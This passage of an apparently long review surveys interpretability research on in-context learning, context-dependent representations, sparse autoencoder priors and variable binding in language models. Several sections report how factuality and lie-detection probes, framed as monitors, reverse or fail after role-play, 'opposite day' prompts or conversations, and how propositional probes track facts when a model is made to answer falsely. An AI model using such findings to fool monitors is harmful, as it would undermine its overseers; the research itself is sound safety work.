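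The procedure a model uses to learn in context may also not survive further training. Singh's (2025) dissertation, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, studied small transformers that acquired in-context learning without explicit training for it. With prolonged training, the ability could fade as the models came to rely on what they had stored in their weights. The two strategies shared two of the three sub-circuits that make up the induction circuit, so they helped each other at first and competed later. An explanation of how one version of a model learns in context may therefore not apply to the next version.

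### Longer prompts

Most of this evidence comes from short, orderly prompts. Bakalova and colleagues used at most ten examples of a few words each, and Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning within texts of 512 tokens. Current models accept far longer prompts, such as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens for the Qwen3 family.

The method of cutting connections is harder to apply to longer prompts. Ten examples form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Researchers can treat all connections of one type as a group, as Bakalova and colleagues did, but that works best when a prompt has similar parts in a regular order. A long prompt may combine instructions, documents, examples and earlier conversation, and parts of it may conflict. Even the experiment with ambiguous verbs, which involved only two candidate tasks, required a more complicated circuit.

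Another approach summarises a prompt's effect in a single object, such as a function vector. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the separate ΔW for each token with one fixed change for the whole prompt. They computed it from up to 100 sample queries, and with enough samples it also worked well on new queries. But the model had only one layer and was trained on linear regression, and they expect that for transformers in general, no fixed change can represent a prompt exactly. It is unknown whether a short summary could describe what a real language model has learned from a hundred-page prompt.

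### In-context learning without language

The regression transformers show that a network can learn in context without having been trained on any text. Reinforcement learning offers older examples. In 2016, Duan and colleagues trained recurrent networks as agents that could, with their weights fixed, adapt to an unfamiliar maze from one attempt to the next. In both cases, the researchers deliberately trained the networks on many related tasks so that training rewarded adaptation. Language models instead acquire the ability from predicting text, and something about human language may be responsible. Singh found that certain uneven patterns in the training data are crucial. One is burstiness, where an item that is rare overall occurs several times close together, as a character's name does in a novel. Language is bursty, but other kinds of data may not be.

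Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, looked for in-context learning in Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. They wrote 100 rules that turn one eight-bit string into another. One rule flips every bit, then sets the first four to zero, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. They encoded 0 and 1 as two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2, and as two random digits for the Qwen3 language models. Each prompt contained 1 to 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string.

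In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% of the strings exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model about 35%. Guessing the most common output in the prompt did worse and didn't improve with more examples, so the models must have used the new string as well. Evo2 also learned from examples in a more natural task, recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins).

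The experiment establishes that in-context learning can emerge from predicting sequences without human language. It doesn't require an ordinary transformer either, since Evo2 combines attention with convolutional layers. But the comparison doesn't show that Evo2 learns better than Qwen3. Breslow and colleagues designed the format to be unfamiliar, and it may suit a model that has seen little except long sequences of four letters. Qwen3 scored only 12.5% on the rule that leaves the string unchanged, though it learns that rule easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

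Evidence from images is weaker. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions that large vision models have also shown in-context learning. This claim is based on a study in which Bai and co-authors trained transformers on sequences of images. Breslow and colleagues object that the study's prompts were largely consecutive video frames, so the model may have been continuing a video instead of inferring a rule.

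The difficulty therefore seems to come from training a large model to predict varied sequences, whether or not they are text. It doesn't follow that the same explanations apply to every kind of data. Breslow and colleagues measured only Evo2's answers, not its activations, so Evo2 could be using induction heads, something like function vectors, or a mechanism that language models lack.

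## Internal representations whose meaning shifts with context

A prompt can add information to a model's activations, as function vectors show. It might also change what existing directions there mean, but most interpretability methods assume that it doesn't. Researchers label an SAE feature or train a probe on one set of texts, usually short ones, and then interpret that direction the same way on every other input. If a direction represents "true" at the start of a conversation and "false" ten messages later, a monitor that relies on it will classify false statements as true.

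### A factuality probe during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a reversal of this kind in Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded the activation h at the answer token. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives answer a to question q the score

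φ(q, a) = w · h + b

where training chooses w and b so that correct answers score high. To summarise how well the probe separates the answers, they added up the differences over all questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

Suppose the probe scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −3 for the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The question then adds 2 − (−3) = 5 to the margin. If a conversation swaps the two scores, the question adds −5 instead. A shift that affects both scores equally doesn't change the margin.

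The first version of the probe failed when Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. Its margin on new science questions became negative, and a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. These probes may have learned to recognise the answer the model is expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, still labelled by which answer is true. A probe that only tracked the expected answer would fail on this mixture.

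They then replayed two prewritten conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for generic questions, but it turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", so the improved probe now rated the false answers as more factual. This happened in nearly all the layers where the probe had originally worked.

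The model's own answers changed along with the probe. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions was 77.8% with no conversation before them and 0% afterwards. On generic questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. (For the consciousness questions, the researchers count a denial of experience as factual, which some philosophers would dispute. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.)

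Several variations help narrow down the cause. A conversation that Gemma itself took part in had much the same effect as the replayed ones. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science fiction had a much weaker effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more. Adding a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly restored the margin.

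The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and barely visible in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may be worse at using context. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, also showed the opposite-day reversal. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test Qwen3 14B on questions about consciousness, because it answered them no better than chance even without a conversation.

The effect of steering can also reverse. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction in the activations at the token before the answer, and adding it made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made Gemma more likely to say "no" to the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

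### Concept, belief or a faulty probe

The reversal has at least three possible explanations. The model may now represent truth along a different direction, it may now treat different claims about chakras as true, or the probe may never have measured truth.

The margin in the scripted argument reversed with every change of speaker, which fits poorly with a lasting change of mind. Lampinen and colleagues take the reversals as a sign that the model represents the position of whichever role it is playing. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on plain true and false statements, then used them to score false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light.

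Prompts changed what the model said but had little effect on how its activations represented truth. Even fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe's scores for the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. By comparison, fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment raised the scores for false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities by 0.28. The role did affect the probe's scores somewhat, since role-play lowered them less for the persona's own false beliefs than for other false statements.

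The conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' results may come from a difference in set-up. Sturgeon and colleagues told the model who it was or gave it biographical facts about the character, whereas in the chakras conversation the model had apparently already made the disputed claims itself several times.

The third explanation has the most direct support. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B. Half came from personas that reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the false answers, especially when the true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

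Three tests checked what the probes were tracking by separating truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model is given the answers "(13)", which is true, and "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction. A probe that scores "[11]" higher is tracking obedience to the instruction. Another test made the false answer more probable, and the third gave the persona a false private belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three and separated true from false answers best under role-play. It was trained on elementary facts, some with answers that conflicted with an instruction.

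The opposite-day control separates truth from the expected answer but not from what the character believes, because someone playing opposite day still knows the right answer and deliberately gives the wrong one. A probe for the character's beliefs would therefore pass the control, then reverse when the character came to believe in chakras.

If some direction tracks truth in every context, researchers had the wrong probe; otherwise, the representation itself has changed. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe suggests that a more stable direction exists, at least for personas set by a single system prompt. Finding one may be harder in a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They also measured activations after the answer, so they could not verify that their probe's direction influences what the model says.

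### The prior in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders raise a related problem, because they are trained on each position in a text separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the positions have in common. In two language models, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary at a given position, rose steadily from the beginning of a text onwards, but it stayed nearly constant in artificial data with the same statistics at every position. Combinations of the activations at the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of an activation, whereas 500 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would explain about 22% of the variance of a random vector.

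An SAE's training objective contains no term that connects positions. For a text of T tokens it minimises

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ‖zₜ‖₁ )

These are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty for the activation xₜ at position t, where D is the dictionary and ‖zₜ‖₁ adds up the strengths of its entries. Minimising a quantity is the same as maximising e to the power of minus that quantity, which turns the sum into a product. In Bayesian terms, the factors with the squared error measure how well the codes fit the data. The remaining factors are the prior, which expresses what the method expects of the codes before it sees any data:

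P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λ‖z₁‖₁) × e^(−λ‖z₂‖₁) × … × e^(−λ‖z_T‖₁)

The positions are independent and identically distributed, which means each has its own factor and all the factors have the same form.

Suppose λ is 1 and a "France" entry has strength 2 at one token, so it contributes a factor of e⁻², or about 0.14, to the prior. If the entry has the same strength at the next token, it contributes another factor of 0.14, just as it would in an unrelated text. But a passage that mentions France is likely to stay about France for a while, so a realistic prior would make the second activation much less surprising than the first. The SAE's prior also implies the same expected number of active entries at token 5 as at token 500, although activations at token 500 vary in more ways. Lubana and colleagues argue that an SAE with too few active entries will represent nearby activations with different sets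 of entries, which contributes to feature splitting.

The data can outweigh a prior. An SAE can activate the "France" entry at fifty tokens in a row, and each model activation it receives already contains information from earlier tokens. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that SAEs miss what the context contributes. Showing that requires comparing them with a method that makes a different assumption.

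### Separating context from new information

Lubana and colleagues propose such a method, called Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into two parts that share a dictionary:

xₜ ≈ Dpₜ + Dnₜ

The code pₜ is the predictable part. An attention layer computes it by comparing the current activation with the earlier ones and taking a weighted average of their codes. The code nₜ describes the remainder, and the method finds it as an ordinary SAE would. Only nₜ has to be sparse, so the method assumes that new information is independent from one position to the next, while the topic can persist. The name "predictable" is slightly too strong, because the weights depend on the current activation.

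The researchers trained this method and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text, the new method and the best SAE both had a reconstruction error of 0.139. The methods therefore differ in how they organise the information, and the researchers compared them on texts where that organisation matters.

One test used garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. Grouping the words by the similarity of their SAE codes produced the misleading reading, with "old" describing "man", while grouping them by their predictable codes produced the correct one. Across 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous controls, like "The sailors man the boat", the similarity between subject and verb hardly changed in the predictable codes but changed considerably in the SAE codes.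 Some of the predictable codes' stability is built in, because an average over earlier words can't change much from one word to the next.

Results were clearer in 50 stories with marked events, where the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. SAE codes tended to group tokens by word instead, for instance putting occurrences of "and" together across events. In chat transcripts, the predictable codes also separated the user's words from the assistant's. The sparse codes, which included ones for optimism and slang, were still about as easy to label as SAE entries.

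The method's training sometimes failed on Llama models until the researchers changed how they enforced sparsity. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context the next word doesn't need, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit those layers. They used only one task, taken from a study of word meanings, to test how changing the codes affects the model's output.

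### New geometry for familiar words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a 4×4 grid. They generated a long sequence by repeatedly stepping from one word to a neighbouring one, and gave Llama 3.1 8B only the sequence. With enough context, the model assigned most of its probability to neighbours of the current word.

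The researchers averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, called the first two principal components. The plot looked like the grid. To measure the change, they added up the squared distances between the averages of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs i, j

This quantity, called the Dirichlet energy, fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy started to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to predict.

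They also tried the days of the week, which already form a ring in the model's activations, and arranged them in a different ring in the prompt. The model learned to follow the new order, but the usual ring remained in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. An existing label for the weekday ring would therefore have remained correct in this case.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) reproduced the grid from *ICLR* but raised a strong objection to that paper's explanation. Removing the model's 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the 32 heads that attend most to the previous token reduced it to 0.30. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Copying is enough for this task, since any word that followed "apple" earlier in the sequence is a neighbour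 of "apple".

The grid survived the removal of the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-token heads. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbour on the grid, to each word's activation. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's activation therefore contains a mixture of its neighbours. The post demonstrates the effect with 16 random vectors. Once the average of its neighbours is added to each vector, a plot of the first two principal components shows a clear grid. The grid may therefore be a by-product of copying information from the preceding word. But previous-token heads are active from the start, so this account doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to emerge.

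In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same geometry in Gemma 3 and OLMo-2 models and tested whether the models could use it. After the sequence, they gave the models examples of a rule such as "name the word two steps down". On a 4×4 grid, the models were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't too hard. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning that researchers can read them but the model makes little use of them in a new task.

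Exact copying doesn't explain everything, however. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a hidden grid in which each location could appear as any of four related words, such as four animals. They left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring locations, but the model still favoured these pairs over invalid ones. An induction head that matches similar words, like the one Olsson and colleagues found, might produce this preference.

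Hosseini and colleagues also measured the angle between successive steps in the path that the activations take as the model reads. On the grids, more context made the path straighter, and straighter paths were associated with better predictions. In question-and-answer prompts, the path straightened through the fixed formatting but not consistently through the answers. They infer that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. They didn't test whether altering the paths affects predictions.

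### Changing activations and fixed meanings

An activation can change throughout a text without any direction changing its meaning. In *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, researchers recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each sentence in short stories. They then fitted a curved surface to these activations, with different regions corresponding to different emotions. As a story turned from happy to sad, the activations moved across the surface. The surface stayed the same, so one set of labels was enough to follow the whole story.

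Overall, the evidence counts against particular methods more than against interpretation itself. Temporal Feature Analysis recovers the events of a story from activations in which SAEs mostly find words. It also recovered the grid more clearly in Park and colleagues' task. Replacing one word's predictable code with another's changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words. Better training data made truth probes more reliable under role-play. But a probe that works in every context researchers have tried may still fail in a new one. Generic test questions are a poor safeguard, because Lampinen and colleagues' probe still worked on them after it had reversed on the chakra questions.

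Some of the difficulty must extend beyond language, because an SAE's objective treats positions as independent whatever the data, and successive video frames usually have even more in common than successive words. Neuroscientists separate slow from fast changes in visual signals, and Lubana and colleagues borrowed the idea from them. Hosseini and colleagues cite evidence that human vision straightens the path of natural videos, much as context straightened the paths in Gemma. Park and colleagues point to experiments in which people saw images ordered by a walk on a graph, and brain scans then showed a representation of the graph.

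These parallels concern people, so they don't establish what happens inside a video model. They also cover only the effect of sequence, which is part of what Lampinen and colleagues observed. The reversal of the factuality probe seems to depend on role-play as well, and a model trained to predict video frames or electricity demand may not need to represent a speaker's beliefs. An image classifier that processes each photograph separately avoids both problems, because earlier photographs can't affect how it represents later ones.

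## Variable binding: representing which attribute belongs to which entity

Even if every feature had one stable meaning and a correct label, a list of active features could leave out which attribute belongs to which entity. "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contain the same words, so an unordered list for either sentence would include Pete, Ann, jam, pie and loving. But when asked what Pete loves, a capable model answers "jam" after the first sentence and "pie" after the second, so its activations must differ in some way that the list doesn't record.

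The missing information is the binding between each person and a food. Giving every combination its own feature, such as "jam that Pete loves", would take too many features, as it would for pairs of colour and object. It also would not help with a name or food the model had never seen. The model can instead reuse its features for Pete and jam, but then it must represent the connection between them separately.

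### From theories of mind to neural networks

The problem is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared classical theories of the human mind, which describe thinking as the manipulation of symbols, with connectionist theories, which describe it as activity in a neural network. Both include mental representations, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that only classical theories give those representations a sentence-like structure. In a passage quoted in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, they say that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. This would explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They were arguing about which theory explains human thought, and they made no claim about how hard networks are to interpret.

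Smolensky replied for the connectionists with a way to represent such structures in a network. His 1990 method takes the tensor product of a vector for a role and a vector for whatever fills it.

In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) treat binding as an engineering problem. They argue that it prevents neural networks from generalising as people do, and divide it into three parts: forming separate entities from raw input, keeping the information about them apart, and combining them to draw inferences. The example with Pete and Ann mainly concerns the second part.

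If a network has one feature each for red, green, apple and pear, and all four are active, the picture could show a red apple and a green pear or a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. It would occur even if each of the four features had its own neuron, so it has little to do with superposition in the sense of storing more features than dimensions.

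Greff and colleagues argue that ordinary networks have difficulty with variable binding because their architecture and weights largely fix how information flows. This applies less clearly to transformers, where attention determines the flow separately for each input. Greff and colleagues themselves list models with self-attention among those that give each object a separate slot.

### Sums, tags and products

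Let each word stand for a vector. Adding up the vectors for the people and foods gives the same result for both sentences, because the order of addition doesn't matter:

Pete + jam + Ann + pie = Pete + pie + Ann + jam

One might try to mark the pairs with tags, adding a vector s to both members of the first pair and t to both members of the second. For the first sentence the sum is

(Pete + s) + (jam + s) + (Ann + t) + (pie + t) = Pete + jam + Ann + pie + 2s + 2t

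In the second sentence, "pie" gets s and "jam" gets t, but the sum is the same again. Tags help only if each token keeps its own vector:

| Sentence | At "Pete" | At "jam" | At "Ann" | At "pie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie | Pete + s | jam + s | Ann + t | pie + t |
| Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam | Pete + s | jam + t | Ann + t | pie + s |

Now "jam" shares a tag with "Pete" in the first sentence and with "Ann" in the second. A transformer can use this scheme because it has a residual stream at every position. But averaging the activations over a sentence before analysing them would erase the difference between the two sentences.

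Tensor products survive addition. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is a table containing every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. Take Pete = (1, 0), Ann = (0, 1), jam = (1, 2) and pie = (3, 1). Then

Pete⊗jam + Ann⊗pie = [1 2; 3 1]

Pete⊗pie + Ann⊗jam = [3 1; 1 2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The two sums differ, although each is a single object. To find out what Pete loves, one multiplies the table by Pete's vector, which picks out the first row. This gives (1, 2), or jam, for the first sentence and (3, 1), or pie, for the second.

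With these simple vectors for the people, the table is a list with one row per person. Greff and colleagues note that the method also works with other vectors for the roles as long as they are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. With such vectors, each person's information is spread over several rows, and retrieving it takes a slightly different multiplication. The disadvantage of tensor products is their size. If both vectors had 5,120 numbers, as many as the residual stream of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the table would contain about 26 million numbers.

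### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that language models use tags to bind entities to their attributes. They mostly studied LLaMA 30B. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked to name Bob's city. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand and recall that its capital is Bangkok.

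Feng and Steinhardt hypothesize that the model assigns an abstract binding ID to each pair of a name and a country. The activations at "Alice" would contain the name and ID 0, and those at "France" would contain the country and ID 0. "Bob" and "Thailand" would get ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country with the same ID as Bob. The hypothesis makes two predictions, which they call factorizability and position independence.

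Factorizability means that the only information in a word's activations that affects the answer is the word's own content and its ID. To test this, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt with different people and countries. They replaced the original prompt's activations at "France" with those at the second prompt's first country, say Japan, and kept the other stored activations unchanged. The model then connected Alice with Japan, while Bob stayed connected with Thailand. If the activations had recorded that Japan belongs to a particular person in the second prompt, the model shouldn't have connected Japan with Alice. Replacing the activations at the first name had the corresponding effect.

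Position independence means that the model matches words by ID rather than by position. LLaMA's attention accounts for position separately in every layer, so researchers can make the model treat an activation as if it came from elsewhere in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, making those that seemed to come later more probable whichever person the question was about. The researchers regard this as a general bias towards later words.

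### Exchanging the tags

A more direct test changes only the tags. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model simply adds them to the representation of the content:

activation at entity k = f(entity) + b(k)

activation at attribute k = g(attribute) + c(k)

Here f and g represent content, and b(k) and c(k) are the entity and attribute tags for pair k, which need not be the same vector. The researchers couldn't isolate b(0) or b(1), but they estimated the difference b(1) − b(0) by averaging over 500 prompts with varying names, so that the effect of any particular name cancelled out. Adding this difference to the activations at the first name and subtracting it from those at the second should swap the names' tags. The same procedure works for countries.

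The researchers measured how often the model still gave the original answer, after correcting for its general preference for some countries over others:

| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags exchanged | 0% | 3% |
| Names' tags exchanged | 0% | 1% |
| Both exchanged | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model connect Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, because Alice and France then shared a tag again. Substituting random vectors of the same length had almost no effect (accuracy stayed at 97% or above), so the result depends on the particular directions of the vectors.

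The tags appear to belong to a continuous space. In LLaMA 13B, the researchers erased the difference between two pairs' tags and then added combinations of known tags. Combinations that were far apart worked as new tags, but when they were close together, the model's accuracy was little better than chance.

Tags from one task often worked in another. The researchers erased the tags in prompts about three people and their countries, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, and inserted tags estimated from other kinds of prompt. Tags from prompts about people and fruit gave 80% accuracy and those from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the same task and 31% for random directions. The procedure also worked for groups of three, such as a name, a country and a hobby.

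Sufficiently large models in both the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the interventions became more reliable as the models grew. Feng and Steinhardt consider this a counterexample to the common intuition that larger models are harder to interpret. It covers one skill, tested on short, regular prompts, but it does show that scale doesn't always make a representation messier.

The researchers also found an exception to binding by matching tags. In a multiple-choice task, the prompt assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative" before presenting a film review. The model, Tulu 13B, stored the letter and the option together at the end of the option's text. Copying the activations at the last piece of "Negative" and the space after it from one prompt to the other was almost enough to change which letter the model connected with which option, even though those tokens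 were identical in both prompts. The researchers call this direct binding, and a search only for matching tags would miss it.

### Whether the tag is an order number

In Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments, ID 0 always belongs to the first pair and ID 1 to the second, so the IDs could represent the order in which the pairs appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for a representation of this order in prompts that describe seven objects in seven boxes. One prompt begins "The coffee is in Box Z", lists the other six objects and their boxes in the same form, and ends "Box Z contains the".

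They recorded the activations at the box's letter in the final question and computed their principal components. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one of these components followed the order of the boxes, with the first box at one end, the second next, and so on, whatever letters the boxes had. Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models showed a similar pattern.

Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one prompt the correct answer was "coffee", and the objects after it were stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Successive steps changed the answer to "stone", "map", "map" again instead of "coat", "string", "watch" and "meat". The researchers attribute the repetition to each order number covering a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or skip one. Across 1,000 prompts for each of six relations, the number of steps roughly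 matched the place of the object whose score rose most.

To test whether the direction encodes the order of the boxes or the number of tokens before each one, the researchers added filler such as "I will find out that" to the start of the prompt. This moves every box to a later token but keeps their order the same. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

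Another control used sentences that mention the objects and boxes without putting any object in a box, such as "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The order numbers of the objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly represents order, which the model then uses to bind. The tag is therefore more like a note that "Pete" was the first person and "jam" the first food than a record of who loves what. It gives the right answer as long as the text lists people and foods in corresponding order.

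However, they intervened only on activations in the question, so they did not establish how the model represents order while it reads the original sentences, or which components use it. The prompts were also artificial.

### Reading out whole statements

If a model marks bound words with matching tags, researchers can use the tags to recover what it represents about a text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that return statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) instead of separate features for "Greg" and "nurse". They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

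The method first applies four ordinary probes to every token, for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe returns either a value such as "Peru" or nothing. To decide which name a value belongs to, the method then calculates a binding similarity between the activation at the value and the activation at each name, and chooses the name with the highest similarity.

To find the directions that matter for this similarity, Feng and colleagues took a prompt about two people and erased the binding by moving both names' tags to their midpoint and doing the same for the countries. The model could then only guess, so its average probability of a correct answer was about 0.5. Next they considered a small change x to the first name's activation and y to the first country's, with opposite changes to the second pair, and measured the probability F(x, y) of a correct answer. In a simplified case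 where x and y are single numbers, F might be

F(x, y) = 0.5 + 0.1xy

Changing only x or only y from 0 has no effect on F. With x = y = 1, the first name and the first country match again, and F rises to 0.6. With x = 1 and y = −1, the first name matches the wrong country, and F falls to 0.4. The mixed second derivative of F with respect to x and y is 0.1 and measures how strongly the two changes bind. For real activations, this derivative is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, and the researchers kept its 50 strongest directions.

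Swapping two names' activations along these 50 directions was enough to swap their attributes. This worked even for a third person, although the researchers had computed the directions from prompts with only two people.

They trained the four probes on simple templates, each giving the country, food and occupation of two people, and then tested the complete method on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about the facts directly. The score is the Jaccard index, the number of statements that appear in both the answer and the truth divided by the number that appear in either:

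| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer falsely in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes recovered all six facts in 97% of the templates, but only 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish stories. Part of the drop came from failures to recognise the values. For example, the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories.

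When the researchers replaced the binding step's 50 directions with random ones, the score on templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33. The four probes still recognised names, countries, foods and occupations almost perfectly, but the method matched attributes to people no better than guessing would. Attaching half of the six attributes to the right person gives a score of 0.33, because the predicted and true statements then have three in common out of nine different ones.

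The probes stayed accurate after the instruction "Always answer the opposite", whereas the first version of Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe reversed on "opposite day". But a propositional probe recovers what a text says about invented people, while a factuality probe classifies claims as true or false. When a text contradicted stereotypes about the gender of people in certain jobs, the propositional probes were wrong less often than the model's answers but showed some of the same bias. Feng and colleagues infer that the bias affects binding as well as the way the model answers.

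Their results also suggest that tags are more than order numbers. In texts that referred back to two people as "the former" and "the latter", each phrase had a binding similar to that of the person it referred to, whichever phrase came first. Order of mention alone wouldn't produce this. A more systematic test found that order still had some influence, and the probes failed when one pair was nested inside another. The model's own answers also became less reliable when information came in an unusual order.

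The method has other limits. With three people, the similarity did not clearly separate the second from the third. The probes also derive the relation from the type of attribute, so they label any food as one the person likes and would mislabel "Greg hates cheese". They could not distinguish "Pete loves Ann" from "Ann loves Pete", because both words are names and the sentences differ only in who loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn had this kind of case in mind, and Feng and colleagues leave it to future work.

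### What binding requires of a method

Because of binding, researchers cannot explain a model by examining one activation at a time and listing its features. Under the tag scheme, the activation at "jam" encodes jam and a tag, and researchers can identify the person only by comparing that tag with the tags at "Pete" and "Ann". The last position may not contain all these connections either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 70B to look for the contents of every box at the final token of a prompt and found no consistent representation there.

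Tags are also difficult to label, because the tag of the first pair refers to Pete in one prompt and Alice in another, whereas a feature for jam refers to jam in every prompt. The transfer between tasks showed that the tag's direction can stay much the same, so "belongs to the first pair" may be a correct label everywhere, but a researcher couldn't tell from that label who the first person is. The passages that activate such a feature most strongly would have little in common except the position of a word in a list, so someone labelling a large dictionary could easily dismiss the feature as noise.

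Binding can still be studied despite both difficulties. Interchange interventions located the binding tags, and propositional probes used them to read statements from stories unlike the probes' training templates. The problem isn't specific to text either, as the example of the red apple and the green pear illustrates. But a method must compare activations within the same prompt and include some account of how the model matches tags when it retrieves an answer.

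## How language models retrieve bound entities and apply abstract rules

A model that has tagged Pete and jam as a pair must find that pair again when it reads "What does Pete love?" Feng and Steinhardt's tags and Dai and colleagues' order numbers suggest a simple procedure: the model works out that Pete belongs to the first pair, then retrieves the first food. But Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs, and Dai and colleagues used seven. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 and found that order explains only part of how models handle them.

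### Three ways to find the right pair

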